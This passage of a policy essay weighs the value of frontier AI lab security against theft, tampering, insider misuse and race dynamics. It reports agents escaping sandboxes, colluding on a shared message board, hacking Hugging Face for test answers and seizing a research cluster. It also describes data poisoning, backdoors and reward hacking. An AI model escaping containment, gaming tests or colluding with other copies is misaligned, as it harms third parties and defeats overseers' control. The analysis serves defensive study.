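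The right gap also depends on the thief. Criminals and terrorists can't train a frontier model, so they have to wait for someone to publish one. A government with its own frontier developers may not have to wait as long. Moonshot was selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days before it published the weights, and had presumably been using the model internally for longer. The wait for published weights is therefore a rough upper limit on China's wait for equal capability, provided its developers keep publishing their best models.

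Attackers can already get some dangerous abilities from open-weight models, so security at Anthropic or OpenAI can't keep those abilities from them. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model used the fixes to work out how to attack the unprotected browsers, and it produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

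### Why a gap of months can still matter

These findings suggest that *c* is close to 1 for anyone prepared to wait a year. But a thief doesn't have to wait, so the value of security depends on how much harm a stolen model can do during that year.

Suppose careless owners of a model would do harm at a steady rate for a year, after which society would have adapted to it. If they could download an equally capable model after three months, three-quarters of the harm would happen even without a theft. In that case *c* is 0.75, and halving the chance of theft in the earlier example gains 0.6. If they had to wait seven months, *c* falls to about 0.42 and the gain rises to 1.4. The difference between Raschka's general estimate and Lee and Barry's estimate for hacking could therefore more than double the value of security.

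Harm may instead be concentrated at the start, before defenders have prepared. Suppose defenders need four months to make a model's attacks harmless. If the open-weight equivalent arrives after five months, it does no damage and theft is the only route to harm, so *c* is zero and security keeps its full value. If it arrives after three months, attackers can use it for only one of the four dangerous months, so *c* is 0.25. Even a short gap can therefore justify a lot of security if defenders use the time well.

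Anthropic tried to use the gap this way with Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish without human help. It gave access only to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone about five months later. If someone had stolen Mythos Preview in its first week, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws almost as soon as the defenders did.

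This is the clearest available example of what defenders can do in a few months, although the count comes from Anthropic. Once a flaw is found, someone still has to write a fix and get it to users. The Firefox experiment shows how attackers can exploit delays in that last step, so defenders may need more time than the gap provides.

The published estimates probably also understate how far ahead a thief would get. They measure from a closed model's public release, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a lab finishes a model three months before releasing it, and open models catch up three months after the release, a thief could be six months ahead of anyone who waits for open weights. This hidden part of the gap could grow as labs keep more of their best models for internal research.

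AI also improves more in a few months than it once did. The average gap in Edwards and Emberson's data was 8 points on Epoch AI's general index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in AI hacking ability in a single month, April 2026. Stealing a model just after such a jump would matter far more than stealing one during a period of slower progress. A thief who kept stealing new models would stay at the frontier.

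Finally, *c* could fall. Companies that publish their weights today may stop when their models become more dangerous or more valuable, or governments may stop them. But *c* could also rise, for instance if distillation lets rivals copy more of what closed models can do. A lab has to decide about the strongest protections years ahead, before it knows whether *c* will rise or fall.

### Does the rest of safety depend on security?

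Even with a low *c*, security might not deserve to be the top priority. Some critics point out that any one of several other problems would be enough to cause disaster. A lab that never loses its weights could still build a powerful system that nobody can control. Security and alignment research therefore each multiply the other's value.

Suppose a good outcome requires both that nobody steals a critical model and that its developer has aligned it. If the chance of avoiding theft is 0.4 and the chance of successful alignment is 0.1, the chance of both is 0.04. Raising the chance of avoiding theft to 0.7 would increase the chance of both to 0.07, while raising the chance of alignment to 0.2 would increase it to 0.08. Security would be the higher priority if it were much easier to improve. But security doesn't rank first just because it multiplies the value of other safety work, since every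 necessary condition does the same.

Other critics expect the first developer to be the main danger. In their view, the companies likely to build the most capable systems will do little except scale up as fast as they can, so a thief would be just one more reckless developer. If they are right, the multiplier argument is weaker, because it assumes that the lab is careful and the thief is not. Suppose the thief has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the lab's risk is 5% and the two risks are independent, theft raises the total to about 53%, an increase of 48 percentage points. If the lab's risk is also 50%, theft raises the total to 75%, an increase of 25 points.

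Even if the leading labs are reckless, security has some value, because each additional reckless developer is another chance for things to go wrong. But the more someone distrusts the leading labs, the more weight they should give to changing how those labs behave, because securing a lab's weights also protects its lead, and the lab may not use the extra time for safety.

A few people argue that leaks could help, because if stolen models spread widely, AI companies would lose some of their advantage over competitors and investors might put less money into the next generation. This would happen only if the thief published the weights or sold the model's services. States are the attackers most able to rob a frontier lab, and they would more likely keep the model and the theft secret. The company's profits would then hardly suffer, but the thief would still have the model. People who want to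 slow investment have more dependable tools, such as taxes on AI development.

A more practical objection is that a thief starts behind and has less computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If the computing power used to run a single model were split the same way, China could run about one-seventh as many copies as the United States. The lab may also have used its model for months before the theft, and may have a better one almost ready.

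Having less computing power would most hinder a thief who wants to automate a whole economy or a large research programme, but it would do little to prevent small-scale misuse. The Firefox attacks cost about as much as a laptop. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 attempted a simulated corporate break-in that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. One attempt cost an estimated $46, though the model stalled before the end. The effect on research falls in between. A thief with a seventh of the computing power would make slower progress, but a stolen model that could do AI research might still help a country that was far behind speed up its own work and start to catch up. The thief might not be delayed either, because an attacker already inside the network could take the weights on the day training finishes.

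The most optimistic critics think careful developers could outcompete careless ones. If careful developers control 90% of the world's computing power, and their models can do anything careless developers' models can, they might expect to keep about 90% of the influence that AI brings, even if some dangerous systems are running elsewhere. On this reasoning, the world could tolerate some theft as long as careful developers stayed well ahead.

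A large share of the computing power protects careful developers well only if making their models safe barely reduces speed or ability. If they give up half their performance for safety, that share protects them much less. Defence also has to be roughly as easy as attack. That might be true of competition for customers, or of hacking once the flaws in most software have been fixed. It is probably false for biological weapons, because a small group could release a pathogen much faster than governments could make and distribute a vaccine. Computing power would then be a poor substitute for keeping the model away from that group.

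## Does lab security reduce risks other than theft?

Advocates of high lab security argue that it deserves a higher rank than the risk of theft alone would justify, because the same spending also protects against other dangers. In the Foresight Institute profile *Lisa Thiergart*, Thiergart gives SL5 two purposes: to keep unsafe models away from malicious groups and states, and to contain AI systems that slip out of human control, which would buy time for alignment research. How much this adds to the case depends on the danger. Security built to stop thieves also does a lot to stop saboteurs and dishonest employees, but much less to stop a lab's own models from misbehaving.

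### Sabotage and hidden tampering

A foreign intelligence service that breaks into a lab might alter a model instead of copying it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) uses "sabotage" for attacks that make a model perform worse and "subversion" for attacks that make it serve the attacker. It argues that governments and companies pay less attention to both than to theft.

One argument for worrying about sabotage is that small, covert acts could compound once AI does AI research. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, made this argument in its *Comments in response to the OSTP's Request for Information*, sent to the US government in March 2025. The institute thought such sabotage might even cost the United States its lead. It also runs the task force that wrote the draft SL5 standard, so it has a stake in the argument.

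Suppose a lab's AI systems improve by 10% a month because each generation helps build the next, and a saboteur secretly cuts this to 9%. After two years, the systems are about 20% less capable than they would have been, which puts the lab a little over two months behind. That could be most of its lead over its closest rival. For AI safety, though, losing that time matters mainly if the lab would have used it to be careful.

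Banerjee and Aarne think labs can detect sabotage fairly easily, because a damaged model scores worse on tests. That is probably true of crude damage. Sabotage that slightly slowed progress would be harder to spot, since nobody knows how fast the research should have gone.

Subversion is a more direct threat to safety. An attacker could plant a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour set off only by a trigger such as a particular phrase. A more capable model might have a secret loyalty, meaning that it works for the attacker in every situation. Banerjee and Aarne think that backdoors are already feasible but that current models lack the abilities a secret loyalty would need.

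Attackers can plant some backdoors without entering the lab. In 2025 a lone security researcher placed malicious text in public code that the Chinese company DeepSeek then used to train its R1 model, and the text later let users get past the model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Guards and firewalls can't stop this attack, because the lab collects the poisoned data itself.

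The draft SL5 standard therefore requires labs to hold outside data in a separate area and screen it before use. But Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. In one experiment that Banerjee and Aarne describe, a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

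Security helps more against poisoning attacks that require getting inside the lab. An intruder can study the lab's filters and write data that passes them, or poison the private datasets used late in training, which labs probably check less carefully. An intruder could also replace the finished weights with a poisoned version, although the lab would notice if it kept signed records of the correct file. Keeping intruders out limits them to poisoning public data, which is less reliable because they can't control whether the lab will use it.

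### Misuse by insiders

An insider might use a lab's best model for hacking or fraud without taking a copy. In a mild case in spring 2026, contractors used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. A more ambitious insider could train a model to favour their own interests.

Most of the rules that stop employees from stealing weights also limit this kind of misuse, because they work in much the same way whatever the employee's motive. The draft SL5 standard sets stricter background checks and monitoring for jobs with closer access to the weights. It also requires at least two authorised people to be present in the most sensitive areas and a second person to approve critical operations.

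Security controls are much weaker against executives. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override these controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. A chief executive could have a model trained to be secretly loyal to them, and a security team that reports to that person would find it hard to object. Strict secrecy might make the problem worse, because fewer employees could see what was happening. Independent oversight of the company would help more here than additional background checks.

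### OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It ran them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and left off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each copy was supposed to work alone and stay off the internet.

The models instead used a shared software service inside OpenAI's network as a message board. They exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as dangerous actions that no human directed. The models also took full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

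Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and credentials but no sign of tampering with its public models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that two members of Congress cited the attack in a bill within days of OpenAI's admission.

An independent review found that the attack was larger than outsiders had thought. About 700 agents, or separately running copies of the models, attacked Hugging Face (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). About 1,200 used the message board. The reviewers spent a total of six days at OpenAI (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026), so much of the public explanation still comes from the company.

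The attack showed that blocking a test environment's direct internet access does not isolate it if it can still reach a service that is online, as OpenAI's sandboxes could. OpenAI also missed several warnings. One of its teams saw unauthorised messages and internet use in late May. In late June, staff traced a security alert to the hacking test, but OpenAI let the test continue. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI to discover what its models had been doing.

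OpenAI had also given its internal tests less protection than its public products. It later found that, in the same hacking test, ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. It made this estimate after studying the attack, so the monitoring might do worse against new kinds of behaviour.

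Stronger sandboxes would have dealt with only part of the problem. During training, OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded the research model for cheating and for probing its surroundings. The model was then tested on tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Teaching a model to stop when it gets stuck is alignment work, which a security budget would not normally pay for.

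Agents have misbehaved at other companies too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers. These include agents faking results or ignoring their users' wishes, as well as leaving a test environment.

### Where the overlap ends

Defences against outsiders rely on the lab being able to trust the software it runs internally. A misbehaving model can't be trusted, but it already has legitimate access to the lab's systems, which it needs to do useful work. A stronger perimeter doesn't limit what the model can do on those systems.

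The isolated research network that the draft SL5 standard requires would have kept OpenAI's models away from Hugging Face, but not from the message board or the research cluster, which were both inside OpenAI. A model that does AI research might not need to leave the network to cause harm. Banerjee and Aarne worry, for example, that a misaligned model could tamper with the training of its successor.

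The draft offers some protection inside the network. It allows only approved software near the weights, and it requires experiments written by AI models to run in confined environments elsewhere. Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against misaligned models "substantially overlap" with defences against states, but the first version of their standard contains no measures designed specifically for misaligned AI.

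Ladish told Filan in 2024 that a lab can guard against both spies and misaligned models by limiting what any one person or system can do and by searching its logs for odd behaviour. But a very persuasive AI system might talk several employees into helping it, which a human spy is unlikely to manage. Ladish thought this could be harder to defend against than superhuman hacking, because a lab can disconnect a computer from the internet but its researchers still have to read what the model writes.

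Another approach is to treat the model itself as an insider. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) points out that government programmes define an insider threat as someone with authorised access who does harm, intentionally or not. AI models can fit that description, but most existing rules apply only to people. The paper recommends that the US government test models in the settings where it will use them, monitor them continuously and withdraw their access if they misbehave. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) predicts that security staff will have to protect organisations from AI insiders as well as human ones.

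In September 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency revised its guide to insider threats for the first time since 2020. The new version addresses AI manipulation and the digital identities that software uses, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026).

Pistillo and colleagues call the risks from models and human insiders "functionally indistinguishable", but the comparison has limits because copies of a model are much more alike than two employees are. Requiring two people to approve an action works because an attacker is unlikely to have recruited both. Requiring approval from two copies of the same model does not give that protection if a flaw in training affects both. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Some other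 agents refused to take part, so the copies did not all behave identically, but a lab could hardly rely on them to police one another.

A lab can run a model through thousands of tests and read its written reasoning, which an employer could never do with human staff. But this requires test designers and people who understand how models behave, and a conventional security team may have neither.

### How much of a security budget counts?

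After the attack, OpenAI planned work in four areas: securing its research infrastructure, monitoring models' reasoning, improving alignment and responding faster to incidents. Only the first is clearly lab security in the usual sense. Banerjee and Aarne also list infrastructure security as one of four defences against tampering, alongside checks on training data, tests of finished models and monitoring during use. Neither list includes costs, so a funder can't use them to work out what share of a security budget would help with these problems.

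The table illustrates how the sums might work for a hypothetical budget of $100 million. The last three columns show how much of the spending plausibly counts towards reducing each danger.

| Spending | Cost | Break-ins to tamper with models | Misuse by insiders | Models that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure buildings, guards and shielding | $40m | $20m | $20m | $0 |
| Isolated networks and secure hardware | $30m | $30m | $15m | $15m |
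| Access controls, second approvals and logs | $20m | $20m | $20m | $10m |
| Background checks and staff monitoring | $10m | $5m | $10m | $0 |
| Total | $100m | $75m | $65m | $25m |

On these figures, about three-quarters of the budget counts towards stopping intruders from tampering with models, but only a quarter counts towards containing the lab's own models. Network isolation gets half credit in the last column because it can cut a model off from the outside world but not from other systems inside the lab. None of the budget does much to protect against poisoned public data or a dishonest chief executive.

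The share of the budget that helps contain models depends heavily on construction costs. Without the secure buildings, $25 million of the remaining $60 million, or about 42%, would help contain models. If buildings took 80% of a much larger budget, as they might at SL5, the share would fall to about 8%. These figures may be slightly too low, because a lab could design its buildings with misbehaving models in mind. But Thiergart and colleagues set different building requirements depending on whether a lab wants protection only from theft of weights and encryption keys or also from sabotage and autonomous AI, so the wider protection may cost extra.

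To see what this does to the ranking, let the protection against theft from one dollar of security be worth 1. Suppose that a dollar spent directly on each of the other problems would be worth 0.4 for tampering, 0.2 for insider misuse and 1 for escaping models. The extra benefits of a security dollar are then

*(0.75 × 0.4) + (0.65 × 0.2) + (0.25 × 1) = 0.68*

That would raise security's total value from 1 to 1.68, enough to move it above some rival causes. But most of the increase comes from protection against people. A funder who cared only about escaping models would get a value of 0.25 from a dollar spent on general security, compared with 1 from a dollar spent on containing models.

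Other AI safety priorities can also have side benefits. For example, AI control includes monitoring designed to catch a misbehaving model, which might also catch a spy who uses that model through a stolen account. A funder who counts such benefits for security but not for AI control will unfairly favour security.

Labs can also put containment measures in place sooner. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, predicts that, on the current path, labs will probably not reach SL5 before AI automates AI research. OpenAI had built stronger sandboxes and begun to resume some of its research within about five weeks of discovering the attack. A lab worried about its own models can therefore start with sandboxes, monitoring and limits on access before it has a secure building. Most of these measures would also make theft harder.

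## Does better security slow an AI race or speed it up?

Better security makes theft, tampering and misuse by insiders less likely, but its effect on the race between developers is less certain. Some people in AI safety think protecting models could make companies and governments race harder, leaving less time to make the technology safe. Others expect the leading developer to have room to slow down if its lead is secure. If the first group is right, the strictest security could undo some of its benefits.

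### Protecting the prize

The objection is that better security gives racers a stronger reason to race. If rivals can steal the winner's model, winning is worth less because the lead won't last long, and losing is less bad because the loser can soon have the same model. Better security reverses both effects, increasing the difference between winning and losing that drives a race.

Suppose a country values winning at 10 and losing at 0, and a theft leaves both sides with 5. If the chance of theft is 0.9, winning is worth 5.5 on average and losing 4.5, a difference of only 1. If better security cuts the chance to 0.3, winning is worth 8.5 and losing 1.5, so the difference grows to 7. In general,

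*incentive to win = (1 − q)(W − L)*

where *q* is the chance of theft, and *W* and *L* are the values of winning and losing when no theft occurs.

In *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Peter Jordan thinks that each improvement in security makes racing to build human-level AI more attractive. If anyone could steal any model, nobody could profit from training one, so only a philanthropist would pay to build human-level AI. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build it could dominate everyone else, so the incentive to race would be huge. Jordan leaves misuse out of this argument but accepts that worries about it make the case for security much stronger.

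Jordan also points out that investors don't behave as this theory predicts. States could almost certainly steal models from the leading labs, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion explicitly to build human-level AI. This is probably because a spy agency with a stolen model doesn't take the lab's customers. The lab can sell access for months and then replace the model with a better one. Some companies even invest in models whose weights they give away.

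This also weakens the claim that leaks would slow AI development by cutting profits. Weak security deters so little private investment today that better security probably wouldn't attract much more.

Governments may respond differently, because they would be racing for power rather than revenue. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) assigns rough values to the outcomes a country could face in a race to artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI: 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 1 for racing together and 0 for holding back alone. With these values, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The paper then lowers the value of racing alone to 3, partly because rivals could steal the leader's weights and catch up. A country whose rival holds back then gains nothing by racing.

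If SL5 raised the value of racing alone back to 4, racing would again be the better choice in every case. But the numbers are the paper's judgements, and theft is only one of its reasons for lowering the value. Sabotage and loss of control could also prevent the winner from keeping a lasting advantage, so better protection against theft might raise the value only part of the way back to 4.

The economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) further supports the objection. In the model, three labs compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. In the baseline case, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to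 the pace they would choose together. The same progress would then take 69 months, with about a 6% chance of catastrophe. If a head start mattered half as much as in the baseline, the labs would take about 29 months, and the risk would be 49%.

These figures follow from Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan set the strength of the competition so that the model reproduced an 18-month race taken from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Theft also differs from publication because a thief gets an AI model late, shares nothing in return and keeps the copy from everyone else. Gan leaves foreign rivals out of the model and warns that published findings would reach them too. The results therefore support openness among competing labs more than they support leaving weights where a foreign state can take them.

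### Rivals who can't see each other

Another argument against strict security is that if a country can't steal its rival's best model, it may not know how good that model is and may assume the worst. Suppose two countries are equally advanced, but each sees a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If falling behind would be disastrous, each invests more as a precaution, then notices the other's extra investment and increases its own again. Some people conclude that it might be best for major powers to have access to each other's models.

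Some compare the AI race to the nuclear arms race, in which two countries that can count each other's warheads don't need to build extra ones in case the other has a hidden stockpile. Stealing a rival's model may calm a country's fears in the same way, but it also gives that country a working copy, which can help it go faster. A model that can do AI research helps build its successor, whereas having more warheads does little to help a country build the next one. A small advantage in AI might also keep growing, while a few more warheads add almost nothing to a stockpile of several thousand.

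An economic model supports the claim that hidden progress makes restraint harder. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose research could cause a disaster that wipes out the profits of both. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. But when the firms trust each other only moderately, faster detection can instead tempt each of them to keep going until it sees the other stop. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) compares the problem to nuclear arms control and argues that a slowdown would need both shared information and ways to check it.

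In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm sees the other's capabilities only after a delay. A firm that secretly races during the delay gains a lead of

*L × (1 − g)*

where *L* is the length of the delay and *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible AI development. If *g* is 0.4 and the delay is six months, the cheat gains the equivalent of 3.6 months of full-speed development before its rival can respond. The delay matters most when the danger is moderate. If the danger is low, the firms won't sustain a safe pace however short the delay. If it is high enough, they can do so however long the delay.

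Secrecy therefore does harm, but theft is a poor remedy because it informs only the thief. If a Chinese agency stole an American model, it would learn what the Americans had, but the Americans would learn nothing about China's best model. Anthropic has warned that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for the Chinese military, and leaving American weights unprotected would not reveal such a model.

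Theft could also make an agreement harder to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, argues that two countries can sustain a slowdown only while each still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. This time runs out sooner when the countries are more alike, so a theft that let the follower catch up with the leader might shorten any agreement between them.

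Another possible drawback of strong security is that it makes AI projects harder to sabotage. Some strategists want states to deter each other from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, by threatening to sabotage any project that tries. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if such projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, the threat might depend entirely on missile strikes. A government that wrongly believed a rival was training a dangerous model could then start a war. This risk would be greater the better SL5 worked against sabotage.

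### Five months or seventeen?

Supporters of strict security reply that a theft leaves the leader too little time to be careful. They give the example of two developers, X and Y, which could be companies or countries.

Suppose X has a model that can automate about 90% of AI research tasks. At full speed, X needs four months to train a much better model, and another four months to use that model to train a superintelligent one. Y has stolen the first model's weights but has only a fifth of X's computing power, so each step should take Y five times as long. Y would need 40 months in total, compared with eight for X, and X would win easily.

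However, nobody knows how long the steps will take. From the outside, a step that should take X four months might take from one to 16. X is just as uncertain about Y, so it multiplies this range by five and gets 5 to 80 months. X thinks the true figure has an 80% chance of being in that range. Because losing would be so bad, X plans for the low end, where Y might have superintelligence in five months. X needs eight months even at full speed, so it has no time to spare for safety.

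Now suppose X's weights are secure. Y must first build a model as good as the one X already has. The example assumes this takes 18 months, with an 80% chance of it taking between 12 and 24. X again plans for the low end, which adds 12 months to the earlier five, so it can count on 17 months. If progress is proportional to computing power, X can give 53% of its computing power to safety work and still finish in that time. It also has 12 more months to negotiate with Y.

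The example contains a mistake, because the range of 5 to 80 months applies to one step and Y has two. The table compares the original figures with corrected ones that count both steps.

| | Y has stolen the weights | X's weights are secure |
|---|---|---|
| Time X can count on, original example | 5 months | 17 months |
| Computing power X can spare for safety | None | 53% |
| Time X can count on, both steps counted | 10 months | 22 months |
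| Computing power X can spare for safety | 20% | 64% |

Security gives X 12 more months either way, because Y is likely to need at least that long to catch up without a theft. But the correction makes the most alarming part of the example less serious, because X could still finish two months before Y's earliest likely date after a theft, although it would have little time to be careful.

The results also depend on how much computing power affects speed. In the example, a developer with a fifth of the computing power works at a fifth of the speed. Gan instead assumes that quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles the pace. Y would then be only about 2.2 times slower than X, and could complete both steps in as little as 4.5 months after a theft, or 16.5 months if it had to catch up first. This would make theft more dangerous, but caution would slow X less. With secure weights,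 X could give about three-quarters of its computing power to safety and still finish in 16.5 months.

The 12-month gain looks too large for current conditions. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's Chhabra puts the American lead over China at six to nine months, but thinks it could be closer to 18 months if Chinese developers weren't distilling American models. The example's 18 months may therefore require labs to stop distillation as well as theft. If Y could catch up in six months without stealing anything, X could count on only 11 months under the original arithmetic and could spare about 27% of its computing power. If Y needed only three months, X would have eight months and no computing power to spare.

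X also has to know about the theft. If Y steals the weights secretly, X might slow down because it thinks it has 17 months when it has five. This would make the race look calmer while putting X in more danger. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that theft of weights or research secrets was among the most common events in its simulated AI races. Players who had failed to secure their systems often found out only near the end. This is only weak evidence about real races, because a game's results depend on its designers' rules.

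### Would the leader use the time for safety?

The example so far assumes that X will spend its extra months on safety. If X carries on at full speed, security just helps it win by a larger margin.

There is some evidence that a leading lab would give up time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Two months later, Anthropic delayed training a model, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) put the delay at six weeks or more. In the original example, X would have to give up nine months to use all of its spare time, so six weeks is encouraging but far from enough.

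*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also offers some support. It found that participants who were ahead chose unsafe development less often, while those who were behind had stronger incentives to take risks. This finding comes from exploratory analysis, and volunteers in a game are a weak guide to how a lab or government would behave. If the finding carries over, a secure lead would make the leader more careful but might make its rival more reckless.

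X may also have American competitors. Keeping weights away from China doesn't slow them down, and X could use up its whole advantage racing them. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down, its rivals slow down by less or, for some prizes, speed up. One lab's restraint therefore reduces risk much less than a rule that binds every lab. X is much more likely to spend its 12 months on safety if the government makes its American competitors slow down too.

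Even a careful leader needs a plan for when its lead runs out. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern asks what a country would do with a lead of a year or two before its rivals borrowed, stole or imitated its technology. Without a good answer, the extra time only postpones the problem. In the worked example, X's best use of the time is probably to negotiate a joint slowdown, and it can offer Y more while it is clearly ahead. Y may also be more willing to negotiate if it has little chance of winning.

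### What if the theft comes first?

Some supporters of strong security think governments will eventually insist on protecting AI that matters to national security. In their view, the choice is between getting strong security early and getting it late, so the racing objection rests on the wrong comparison, between a world with strong security and one without it.

They describe what might happen if better security came late. A lab with weak security builds a model that makes AI research ten times faster, despite the risk of theft, because it wants the model for commercial reasons. China steals the model immediately, and soon afterwards the US government locks down the lab. Later models are secure, but China can now do AI research much faster too. To stay ahead, the United States races to build AI far smarter than people.

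In this scenario, weak security allows the theft without discouraging anyone from building the dangerous model, and strong security then protects the model for the rest of the race. If the lab had been secure from the start, the United States would have had a longer lead and more time to negotiate. Banerjee likewise argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that stealing an unreleased model that greatly speeds up research could help a lagging country leapfrog its rivals.

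One objection to securing labs early is that an unprepared lab might have to pause while it installed better security, which would slow the race with no extra effort. But a government in a hurry could let research continue during the installation. The pause might also come too early to be very useful, because researchers can do more with a pause once they have highly capable models to study and to help with safety work. A lab that is already secure is freer to choose when to pause.

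Others doubt that labs will ever be able to stop a determined state from stealing a model. If they are right, the timing reply fails, because a lockdown wouldn't protect later models either. But the racing objection would also be weaker, because security can raise the value of winning only if it works. An SL5 programme that failed to stop state attackers would waste money, but it wouldn't give anyone much more reason to race unless governments wrongly believed it had succeeded.

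Strict security also slows the lab that adopts it. Brundage notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that some people oppose protecting models from states because they think it would slow research too much. Someone who wants a slower race might welcome the slowdown. If strict security cut X's speed by a quarter, its eight months of work would take almost 11, which still fits easily into 17 months. The delay is a bigger problem if only one lab accepts it.

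### Letting rivals check without copying

A possible compromise is for a developer to keep its model's weights secure but let rivals test the model through an API, which lets outside users send requests and receive answers. Rivals would see how capable the model was without getting a copy, so they might feel less need to race.

The weakness is that Y can't be sure it is testing X's best model. X could hide a stronger one or deliberately weaken the test version. Even if X were honest, it would struggle to prove that it had nothing better. Y could also use the model's answers for distillation. Chhabra's estimates imply that distillation may already have cut the American lead by half or more, so access broad enough to convince Y might erase much of the lead X was trying to protect. X could limit Y's requests, but then Y would learn less about what the model can do.

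Inspections could avoid some of these problems. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes a verified pause based on Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project. Each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Training takes place only at audited sites. Counting a rival's chips shows roughly how much it can train but doesn't reveal its model weights, much as counting warheads doesn't reveal how to build them.

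Plan A relies on the United States and China regulating AI together. In the scenario described in *Introducing Plan A*, analysts warn that China would gain a dangerous advantage if the United States slowed down alone. The plan also calls for both sides to make their research transparent, which would mean sharing many of the methods that lab security now protects. In *total research transparency would be nice*, a METR staff member calls this a very tall order because companies would lose valuable intellectual property and the United States would give up much of its lead. The staff member expects a more limited system based on independent auditors. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, similarly suggests that evaluators working inside labs could reveal progress on unreleased models sooner.

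Independent auditors add a security risk, because anyone who can examine a lab's best model is another person a foreign intelligence service could recruit. Highly isolated facilities are also harder to inspect. Designers could reduce this conflict between security and inspection by giving inspectors a controlled way to run tests without copying anything. The United States and China would also both have to trust the auditors. An American organisation such as METR might reassure other American labs, but it would be unlikely to satisfy China without Chinese inspectors or some technical proof.

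### When each side has the better case

The racing objection lowers the value of SL4 and SL5, the levels meant to stop a state, but gives labs no reason to neglect basic protection. A powerful government could still steal a model from a lab at SL3, so reaching that level hardly changes how much that government's rivals gain by winning the race. Even someone who wants the major powers to see each other's models can support keeping those models from criminal gangs.

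For those higher levels, the answer depends heavily on how far ahead the leader would be without theft and how it would use the time. Suppose that preventing a theft gives a careful leader 12 extra months and lowers the chance of disaster by 6 percentage points, but that if the leader races anyway, the larger prize for winning raises the chance of disaster by 3 points. Security is then worth having if the chance that the leader will be careful is more than one in three. If the leader gains only 6 months and the benefit falls to 3 points, that chance must be more than one in two.

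Whether someone wants the leader to stay well ahead also depends on which danger they fear most. A person who thinks AI systems will probably do what their developers intend, but worries that one country could use them to dominate the rest, has more reason to want several powers to have similar models. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI has more reason to want a leader far enough ahead to slow down, provided that leader is willing to do so.

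The evidence that better security would speed up the race by attracting private investment is fairly weak, because investors have already invested heavily in labs that can't keep their models from states. The concern is stronger for governments, which might race much harder if they thought a secure lead would bring lasting power. The case for security is also weaker than the 17-month figure suggests, because the current American lead is shorter and a lab under pressure from domestic competitors may not use it for safety. A funder should therefore give SL5 less credit for slowing the race unless it comes with reliable inspections and a rule that makes every leading lab slow down.

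## Do commercial incentives already take care of lab security?

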